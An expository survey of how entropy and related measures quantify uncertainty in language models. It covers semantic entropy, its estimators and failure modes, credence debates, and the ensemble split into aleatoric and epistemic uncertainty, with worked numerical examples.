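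For free-form answers, the obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning, and semantic entropy starts from such groups. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that some strings don't fit any group. If the possible outcomes of a coin toss are heads and tails, it is unclear where "probably heads" belongs. A long answer can also describe several events at once. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the listed meanings "unexpressed mass".

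### Three probabilities for one claim

Researchers have three common ways to get a probability for the claim that Canberra is the capital:

- They ask the open question and measure how often the model names Canberra, either from token probabilities or by counting samples.
- They present the claim, ask whether it is true or false, and look up the probability of the token "True".
- They ask the model to state a percentage.

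A model's probabilities can be inconsistent across prompts. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the capital of Australia, give "True" 0.99 when asked whether Canberra is the capital, and give "True" 0.3 when asked whether Sydney is. The last two probabilities add up to more than 1, although at most one of the claims can be true. They come from separate distributions, one for each prompt, and nothing in the calculation makes them consistent.

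A stated percentage is also a generated string, so a model may write "95%" on one run and "90%" on another. The distribution over these percentages has its own entropy. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly reveal a degree of belief, though many reports clustered around 95% might.

Wagner and Abend go further, arguing that even an ideal model should give different figures because the prompts set different tasks. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the task is to continue a text about a toss, the probability of "heads" should match how often people write it, and text is a biased record of the world. (Models trained on text tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.) If the task is to predict the toss, the best policy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Saying "heads" 60%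 of the time and "tails" otherwise would be right only 52% of the time. The best predictor's answers therefore have an entropy of zero, though the toss has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The model should give the figure of 60% only when asked for the probability.

Wagner and Abend use this argument to reinterpret earlier experiments in which the measures disagreed. In 2023 Hu and Levy compared the probability a model gave "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with the probability it gave "are" when prompted for the most likely next word. They expected a perfect model to give the same distribution both times, and treated the gap they found as a weakness. Wagner and Abend answer that the prompt calls for the single best word, so the probability of "are" should be close to 1. In 2024 Yona and others compared how firmly models worded their answers with how probable those answers were, and concluded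 that models convey their uncertainty poorly. Wagner and Abend reject that conclusion too, because two models with the same best guess about a person's date of birth should both produce that date every time, even if one states it flatly and the other adds that it is not sure.

Many of the studies Wagner and Abend discuss found that output probabilities exceed the actual rate of correct answers, which they count as evidence for their account. Their account does predict this, but a model that had simply learned poor estimates would also be overconfident, so the finding does not show which explanation is right. Stated percentages are not a reliable standard for the other measures either. Wagner and Abend cite 2023 work that found them better calibrated than token probabilities, and 2024 work that found them often poorly calibrated. They prefer stated percentages because further training could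 correct them without changing the task, not because current models already do the task well.

### Temperature and further training

Temperature changes entropy but not what a model has learned. For two candidate tokens with logits that differ by 2, the entropy runs from 0.13 to 0.84 bits:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
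| 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.84 bits |

Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to sample from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, normally 1. These settings recover the token probabilities the model learned, but they don't show that those probabilities are degrees of belief.

Training after the first stage also shifts entropy. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of text. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used long documents to measure four models that had only been pretrained. Averaged over blocks of 32 tokens, the models' token entropy was close to the actual surprise of the text. A calibrated model would show the same agreement, but Lufkin and colleagues warn that agreement between averages does not prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions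 can cancel.

Developers then train the model on examples of good responses (instruction tuning), and often use reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more probable. The rating applies to each response and not to the distribution. With no other constraint, the model would do best by giving all its probability to the response with the highest rating, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution. If P₀ is that distribution, r(s) is the reward for response s and β is the strength of a KL penalty, the best possible distribution is

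P(s | x) = P₀(s | x) exp(r(s) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example with four strings, suppose raters prefer short answers, which makes r/β higher by 2 for a bare city name than for "It's" followed by a city name. The probability of a bare name rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the sequence entropy falls from 1.47 to 1.00 bits. Canberra still has a probability of 0.9, so the model's answers about Australia are no better despite the lower entropy.

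Rewards for content also affect probability and entropy. If raters favour Canberra over Sydney by the same margin, Canberra's probability rises to 0.985 and the entropy over the two cities falls to 0.11 bits. If they mistakenly favour Sydney, Canberra's probability falls to 0.55 and the entropy rises to 0.99 bits.

Wagner and Abend cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings made models' outputs less diverse, an effect known as mode collapse. They suggest this may be a reasonable response to a new goal, since a model meant to give the best answer need not vary it. Either way, lower entropy after such training is weak evidence that the model has learned more facts. The same caution applies to comparing models from different developers, because their training methods differ.

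### Entropy over a long piece of reasoning

Many models now write intermediate steps before the final answer, so the average token entropy can cover hundreds or thousands of tokens. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, claims that token entropy over such responses is unrelated to whether they are correct. He gave 18 physics and mathematics tasks to three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Six tasks needed textbook results, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as Earth. Six changed a law of nature, for instance by making gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.5. The last six used more extreme changes, such as five-dimensional space. He measured entropy in nats from the ten most probable tokens at each position.

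The largest model solved all six textbook tasks, four of the tasks with a changed law and one of the extreme tasks. Its mean entropies were 0.091, 0.103 and 0.102 nats. The smaller models also had similar entropies across the categories while their accuracy varied between 0% and 67%. Gamal Eldin then gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 problems at each of three levels, with these results:

| Problems | Accuracy | Mean token entropy |
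|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 95.0% | 0.172 nats |
| Competition mathematics, level 3 | 81.9% | 0.167 nats |
| Competition mathematics, level 5 | 61.8% | 0.186 nats |

The Llama results cover too few tasks to show that entropy is flat. There were six tasks per category, and for the smallest model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in entropy between the textbook tasks and the tasks with a changed law runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.13 nats. That is wide compared with the model's mean entropy of about 0.35 nats. Gamal Eldin had also decided in advance to call entropy flat if the category means lay within 0.10 nats of one another, so the largest model's entropy could have doubled from 0.091 nats and still counted as flat.

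The test on GPT-4o mini includes enough test problems to show that mean token entropy barely reflects the difficulty of a category. But Gamal Eldin also concludes that entropy cannot help flag unreliable answers, and to show that he would have to compare individual right and wrong answers. Suppose every right answer had a mean entropy of 0.16 nats and every wrong one 0.19. Entropy would then separate them perfectly, yet the category means would be 0.162 nats at 95% accuracy and 0.171 at 62%, a smaller difference than the one he found and treated as negligible.

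He also argues on theoretical grounds that entropy cannot depend on whether a problem lies beyond the model's training, because the weights, temperature and preceding text determine it. This does not follow. The preceding text includes the problem, so the entropy can still differ between easy and hard problems.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers from five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems and short logic puzzles. At every token they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution, a score based on the probability of the chosen token alone, and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on how strongly that probability responds to small changes in the model's weights. They also calculated corresponding measures for the final answer, based on how the model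 would score that answer at each point in the reasoning. They summarised each of the six resulting curves per response by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

A simple statistical classifier trained on these 30 numbers predicted whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 on the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on the logic puzzles. For one model, the first 300 tokens of an arithmetic solution were enough for an AUROC of 0.80. Uncertainty fell during both right and wrong solutions, but it fell more steeply and less evenly in the right ones.

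Most of the predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token. Uncertainty about the eventual answer did slightly worse. When Grünefeld and colleagues tested the measures separately, entropy reached 0.78 and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty did slightly worse. These results contradict the claim that token entropy carries no information about correctness, at least for small models on arithmetic. They don't show that a user could set one entropy threshold and apply it everywhere. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model and set of problems, using solutions already marked right or wrong. On the logic puzzles, two of the five models scored barely above chance.

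### Are output probabilities credences?

An entropy score can help find errors whether or not a model has beliefs. Whether it has them matters for the stronger claim that low entropy shows the model is sure. Researchers often describe models as having credences, or degrees of belief in propositions. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean this literally, since many want models to be honest about their own confidence. Calibration is not enough for such honesty, because a model could imitate a well-calibrated person.

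Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe it. Credences about the space might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. They also argue that even if models have credences, output probabilities may not measure them. Measuring credences this way requires a rule that links tokens to propositions. To see the difficulty, suppose a model answers the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" with "Yes" at a probability of 0.60, "Absolutely" at 0.10, "No" at 0.10, "Probably" at 0.12 and irrelevant words at 0.08.

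| Rule | Credence | Entropy of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |
| Sum over all affirmative answers | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
| Affirmative answers as a share of affirmative and negative ones | 0.875 | 0.54 bits |

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Using the probability of "Yes" alone ignores other ways of agreeing. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative answers still gives too low a credence, because some probability goes to words unrelated to the question. Taking the affirmative share of the total for affirmative and negative answers solves that problem but ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Including "Probably" is difficult too, because the word conveys a degree of confidence and also has its own probability, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities,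 so any rule tied to one wording is arbitrary.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend the third rule in the table, which applies to any proposition. They find it natural that a model with a stronger belief would be more likely to say yes. They deliberately leave out hedged answers. In their view, "I am quite sure that p" combines agreement with a comment on the speaker's own state, and a rational speaker's comments should match her credence. If the comments helped define the credence, nobody could check whether the two matched.

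This gives odd results when a model usually hedges. A model that answers "Probably" 98% of the time and "Yes" 2% of the time would have a credence of 1. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model's words do not match its credence, but the rare "Yes" does not seem to be better evidence of what the model believes than the usual "Probably".

They also limit the proposal to models that have beliefs. A false belief is defective, but a pretrained model only has to match its training text, including the false parts. Training that rewards truthfulness could make truth the standard for a model's internal states. But if Wagner and Abend are right, training a model to give good answers also pushes probability towards its best guess. A probability of 0.99 for "Yes" might then reflect a policy of always giving the best answer, even if the model's credence was only 0.7. Hofweber and colleagues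 similarly accept that their rule would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more open to the idea that predicting text could produce beliefs. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas because it was useful. However, they doubt that anyone can identify a model's beliefs from its outputs alone. Economists can learn a person's credences by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. One method is to use probes, small programs that try to read beliefs from the model's internal activity.

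"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four conditions, each a matter of degree, for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a claim makes little difference and a claim and its negation do not both seem likely. It should also take the same form across subjects, and the model should use it in producing text.

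The two accounts would differ on the model that gives "True" a probability of 0.99 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. For Hofweber and colleagues, a suitably trained model with these probabilities has credences, but they break a rule of rationality. For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is part of what makes something a belief. One small conflict would not rule out belief, since people are inconsistent too, but more conflicts would weaken the case for calling the probabilities beliefs.

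## Semantic entropy: measuring spread over meanings

Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of a distribution over meanings, in which the probability of each meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* as a measure of uncertainty that works with a single, unmodified model and needs no extra training. Farquhar and colleagues revised the calculation in 2024 and tested it on more models and subjects.

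### The algorithm

A program samples several answers to the same question from the model, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Canberra" alone is not a claim and cannot entail anything, so the program attaches the question to each answer before comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

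The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. This saves time and would be enough if the judgements were perfect, because two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. A real classifier's judgements may not follow that rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

The probability of a meaning c is the sum over the strings s that express it, and semantic entropy follows from these sums:

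P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x).

The simplest way to estimate P(c | x) is to count samples. Suppose a model gives these ten answers to the question about Australia's capital:

| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | Sydney |

The strings have shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 1.97 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. The other 1.25 bits come from the choice of wording. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy of these grouped shares discrete semantic entropy. Computing it requires only the text of the answers, so it works with services that do not return probabilities.

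The other version uses the probabilities of the sampled strings. If the model gives the four strings above probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the two groups have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10. The remaining 0.10 belongs to strings that did not appear in the sample. Dividing by the total of 0.90 gives shares of 0.89 and 0.11 and an entropy of 0.50 bits. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues first normalise each string's probability for length, so a five-token answer with a probability of 0.15 counts as 0.68 and a two-token answer with the same probability counts as 0.39. They acknowledge that this normalisation has little theoretical justification.

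The 2023 formula instead averaged the surprise of the groups with equal weights. For groups with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, this gives 1.82 bits, although two outcomes can have at most 1 bit of entropy. Kuhn and colleagues described the estimate as unbiased, but that would require counting each group once for every sample in it. The 2024 version weights each group by its share, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it detected errors about as well as simple counting.

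### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical.

Farquhar and colleagues' definition of confabulation excludes consistent errors learned from the training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Any of these may look like a confabulation to a user who sees a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to call them all hallucinations, because their mechanisms differ and need separate treatment.

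### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which come with a supporting passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over strings. Using only the number of groups as the measure gave 0.79 and 0.66. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, since lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

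The 2024 experiments used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and four other datasets, which covered general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and elementary arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues tested 400 questions from each and had GPT-4 grade the answers. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset:

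| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups of ten sampled answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability that the model labels its answer true, after a prompt with sampled alternatives and graded examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | String probabilities, normalised for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

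Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues expected it might become more competitive.

They also inferred that confabulations are a main category of error, because embedding regression can detect other kinds of mistake and still did worse. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment did not sort the wrong answers by cause, and the classifier's low score could also be due to having only 400 graded questions per dataset to learn from. The researchers had also removed the supporting passages, because with them the models made too few errors to study. The results therefore provide little evidence about how common confabulations are when a system has the relevant document.

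A paragraph contains many claims, and two samples may differ only in which facts they mention, so Farquhar and colleagues measured semantic entropy claim by claim. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged over the six questions. This flagged false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. With four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values (0, 0.81, 1, 1.5 or 2 bits). The researchers attributed most of the procedure's errors to poorly targeted questions.

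### Too few samples

Estimating semantic entropy by counting how often each meaning appears in ten samples tends to give too low a value. If a model names Canberra with probability 0.9 and Sydney with probability 0.1, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but estimates from ten samples average 0.38, mainly because about a third of the time no sample names Sydney. The shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings. Ten samples can never give an estimate above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers with different meanings and the true entropy is 6.64 bits.

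McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a solution from ecologists, who estimate how many species an area contains from a limited number of sightings. If many species appear only once in the sample, others have probably escaped notice. With n samples, k observed meanings and f₁ meanings that occur once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

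k × n / (n − f₁).

Suppose six of ten answers name Canberra, two name Sydney, one names Melbourne and one names Brisbane. Then k is 4 and f₁ is 2, so the estimate is 5 meanings, one of them unseen. To correct the entropy, McCabe and colleagues multiply each observed share by 4/5, which leaves 1/5 for the unseen meaning. They then divide each term of the entropy sum by the probability that a meaning with that share would appear at least once in ten samples, which gives rare meanings more weight. These two steps raise the entropy estimate from 1.57 to 2.05 bits.

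The Good–Turing formula fails if every answer has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues so combine it with another estimate that uses the entailment classifier's probabilities, which counts two partly overlapping answers as more than one meaning but less than two. They tested the combined method on four datasets and five models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. It had a lower mean squared error than plain counting in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For a Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

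The correction also made semantic entropy better at identifying wrong answers. Among the eleven uncertainty scores that McCabe and colleagues compared, the corrected version ranked fourth or fifth at this task, while both standard versions ranked between seventh and last. A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't guarantee such an improvement, because the AUROC would be the same if every estimate were too low by the same amount.

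Another remedy is to measure the total probability of the unseen answers separately. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) used this quantity as a sign of uncertainty, while acknowledging that it ignores uncertainty among the answers that do appear. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, combined both sources of uncertainty using evidence theory, which can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the earlier example, the sampled strings had a total probability of 0.90. The standard calculation rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, ignoring the missing 0.10. Evidence theory can instead assign that 0.10 to "any answer at all", and can give weight to pairs of answers with related meanings. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues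 report that this significantly improves uncertainty estimates.

### Answers in the wrong group

Mutual entailment can separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. In their biography test, they used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but it can also group dates that contradict each other. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", so if it comes first, the program may put all three in one group.

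McCabe and colleagues took GPT-4o mini's answers to 131 questions and compared automatic groupings of them with a person's. When the person judged that all the answers to a question meant the same thing, a DeBERTa classifier put 11% of answer pairs in different groups, and GPT-4o mini put 20%. These mistakes raise the estimated entropy, whereas failing to sample rare meanings lowers it. The two errors can partly cancel out, so improving the sampling without improving the grouping could make the estimate less accurate.

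Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, address the problem for answers of varying length. Their program first groups identical answers. It then joins answers with very similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and checks entailment only for the pairs that remain. Finally it reconsiders borderline pairs. With 500 questions per dataset, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in every test:

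| Questions | Model | Entailment only | Combined grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passages | Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD with passages | Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| SQuAD without passages | Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| SQuAD without passages | Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |

The gains were largest when the models had the passages. In that setting, ordinary semantic entropy did little better than guessing. Tong and colleagues attribute these low scores to errors being rare, but rarity alone does not lower an AUROC, though it makes it less precise. They also rephrased each question and pooled the answers to all versions. Without the new grouping, this lowered the AUROC in three of the six tests and raised it in the other three.

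### Degrees of similarity

Even a good grouping treats every pair of groups as equally different. If half the samples answer "1998" and half "1 October 1998", semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between 1998 and 1975. Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and others proposed in 2024, replaces the groups with a table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, a simple version of the table is

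K = ½ × [1, s; s, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues, two numbers that summarise the table, are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. They add up to 1, so one can put them into Shannon's formula as if they were probabilities, and the result is called the von Neumann entropy. It is 1 bit for unrelated answers, 0.81 bits at a similarity of 0.5, 0.29 bits at 0.9, and zero for identical answers. The published method derives the similarities from an entailment classifier and spreads them through the network of answers, so that two answers with a common neighbour also count as related. Nikitin and others proved that one choice of similarities reproduces ordinary semantic entropy.

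Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, which Dang Nguyen and others introduced in 2025, compares each answer with all the sampled answers and gives a lower score when it has close matches:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f(i, j) / τ),

where f is the similarity of answers i and j and τ sets how much close matches count. With τ = 1 and natural logarithms, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten completely different ones −2.46. An entropy cannot be negative, so these scores are useful only for ranking.

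McCabe and colleagues included both methods in their comparison of eleven scores. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for each score's rank at identifying wrong answers:

| Score | Rank |
|---|---|
| Number of meanings, from entailment probabilities | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Number of meanings, combined estimate | 1–4 |
| Entropy over strings | 3–4 |
| Semantic entropy corrected for unseen meanings | 4–5 |
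| Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, both standard versions | 7–11 |

An estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce did as well as kernel language entropy, even though the estimate ignores how probable each meaning is. Entropy over strings beat standard semantic entropy, reversing the 2024 result. McCabe and colleagues used different models and handled length normalisation differently, and either difference may explain the reversal. The advantage of grouping by meaning therefore depends on the setting.

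*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also uses the structure of similarities among answers, and extends the approach to individual claims in long texts. Zhao and colleagues proved that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, and report that it outperformed existing methods across 24 combinations of model and dataset. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for token entropy, but this comparison does not show how much the new method adds to ordinary semantic entropy.

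Results on newer models are much weaker. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven datasets and found AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.624 for standard semantic entropy, close to guessing on several of them. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample falls into one group. Across the models they tested, this happened on 39% to 99% of wrongly answered questions, depending on the dataset, with the highest share on a set of financial summaries. Correcting for unseen meanings changed the GPT-5.4 scores by at most 0.025, because when many samples all fall into one group, there is no sign that other meanings are missing.

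But Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, without checking entailment. Two summaries that differ only in a company name or a figure can have very similar embeddings, so answers in the same group may still disagree. Von Neumann entropy, which uses the same similarities without a cutoff, raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on reading handwritten cheques, so the cutoff had discarded useful information on these two tasks. On the other five datasets the gain was at most 0.07, and with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 on the summaries. The datasets had 30 to 200 questions each, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

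### Predicting the spread from the prompt

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra computation on new prompts by training a small "student" model to predict the spread before the language model writes anything. The researchers first sample answers to many training prompts and convert them into embeddings. The student then learns to predict the distribution of these embeddings from the language model's internal representation of each prompt. For a new prompt, high entropy in the predicted distribution is a warning that the language model is uncertain. The distribution can also be used to check whether a particular answer lies in a probable region.

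On TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the students predicted errors about as well as the sampled spread they had learned from, and did so faster. But a student learns how much the answers vary, not which of them are true, so it also misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Semantic entropy probes take a similar shortcut by estimating semantic entropy from a model's internal activity.

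### What a perfect estimate would measure

With unlimited samples and perfect grouping, the calculation would give the exact entropy of the model's distribution over meanings for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. Researchers disagree about whether semantic entropy measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and notes that it is zero when every sample repeats the same wrong answer. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also classifies it as aleatoric. But Tong and colleagues present their extension as a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, although they say that their analysis does not separate the two kinds.

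Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Semantic Energy* calls uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness in generating the text. This definition takes the trained model as given, so any spread in its answers counts as aleatoric, including a spread over possible capitals of Australia. If aleatoric uncertainty is instead defined as what would remain for a perfect predictor, the same spread is epistemic, because a perfect predictor would always answer Canberra.

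Under either definition, we cannot tell from semantic entropy alone why the distribution is spread out. A value of 0.47 bits could reflect missing knowledge, an accurate record of other people's mistakes, or a question with two valid answers, and more samples would not distinguish these cases. Kuhn and colleagues mention mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty but did not use it because it is hard to estimate for very large models.

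## Splitting entropy by comparing several models

A weather forecaster can be certain that the chance of rain is 50%. On another day, her best estimate might be 20%, but based on so little data that the true chance could easily be much higher. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Entropy doesn't distinguish them, since it is 1 bit for the first forecast and only 0.72 bits for the second, about which she knows less. Comparing several weather models that all fit her data could show the difference. Suppose they all give estimates near 50% on the first day, but estimates ranging from 0% to 40% on the second.

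Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble and often build one by training the same kind of network several times from different random starting points. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026) describe ensembles as the most common way to represent uncertainty about which predictive distribution is right.

### Deriving the split

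Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m gives the distribution q_m over the possible answers to a question. The ensemble's prediction is their average, q̄. If the answers really followed q_m, predicting with q̄ would have an average surprise of

−Σ q_m log₂ q̄ = H(q_m) + KL(q_m || q̄).

This is the cross-entropy identity with q_m in place of the true distribution. Averaging over all members turns q_m on the left into q̄, so the left side becomes the entropy of the ensemble's prediction:

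H(q̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(q_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(q_m || q̄).

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. If one model were right and nobody knew which, finding out would lower the entropy of the answer by this amount on average. The term is zero when all the models assign the same probabilities to the possible answers.

Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), fixing one model removes all uncertainty about which model is right, so that model's entropy must be aleatoric. Since we don't know the right model, we average this entropy over the candidates. Neil Houlsby and others proposed the split in 2011 for active learning, and Stefan Depeweg and others developed it as a measure of predictive uncertainty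 in 2018. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this split arguably the most common entropy-based approach.

The table applies the split to ensembles of two models that answer the question about Australia's capital. Each model divides its probability between Canberra and Sydney, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Members' probabilities for Canberra | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
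|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the models favour different cities, just over half of the entropy counts as epistemic. When both are evenly split, all of it counts as aleatoric, which would be correct for a coin toss but is wrong here because neither model has learned the capital. When both give Sydney a probability of 0.99, the total entropy is low and the mutual information is zero, even though each model's surprisal for the right answer is 6.64 bits. Comparing models therefore reveals a gap in knowledge only if their predictions differ.

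### The two coins

The split also separates the coin that someone has tossed 10,000 times from the one she has never tossed. Each possible bias θ now acts as a member of the ensemble. For the untested coin, where every bias is equally likely, the average entropy is

∫ H(θ) dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits,

so the total of 1 bit splits into 0.72 + 0.28. For the tested coin, nearly all the plausible biases are very close to 0.5, and the mutual information is only about 0.00007 bits.

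Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the untested coin's bias would remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the next toss on average, and seeing one toss gives the same amount of information about the bias on average. Houlsby and others used this second interpretation in Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), a method that selects the examples whose labels should reveal most about the model. BALD would select the untested coin to toss, whereas a method based on total entropy would rank both coins equally.

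Mutual information also gives a sensible result when learning raises entropy. For the coin that lands heads eight times and then evens out over 1,000 more tosses, the entropy rises to 1 bit but the mutual information drops from 0.06 to 0.0007 bits.

Even so, mutual information differs from Keynes's weight of evidence, which always increases with new evidence. After 20 heads in a row, the mutual information is 0.0277 bits. If the next toss is a tail, it rises to 0.0288 bits, although the person now has more evidence.

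### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

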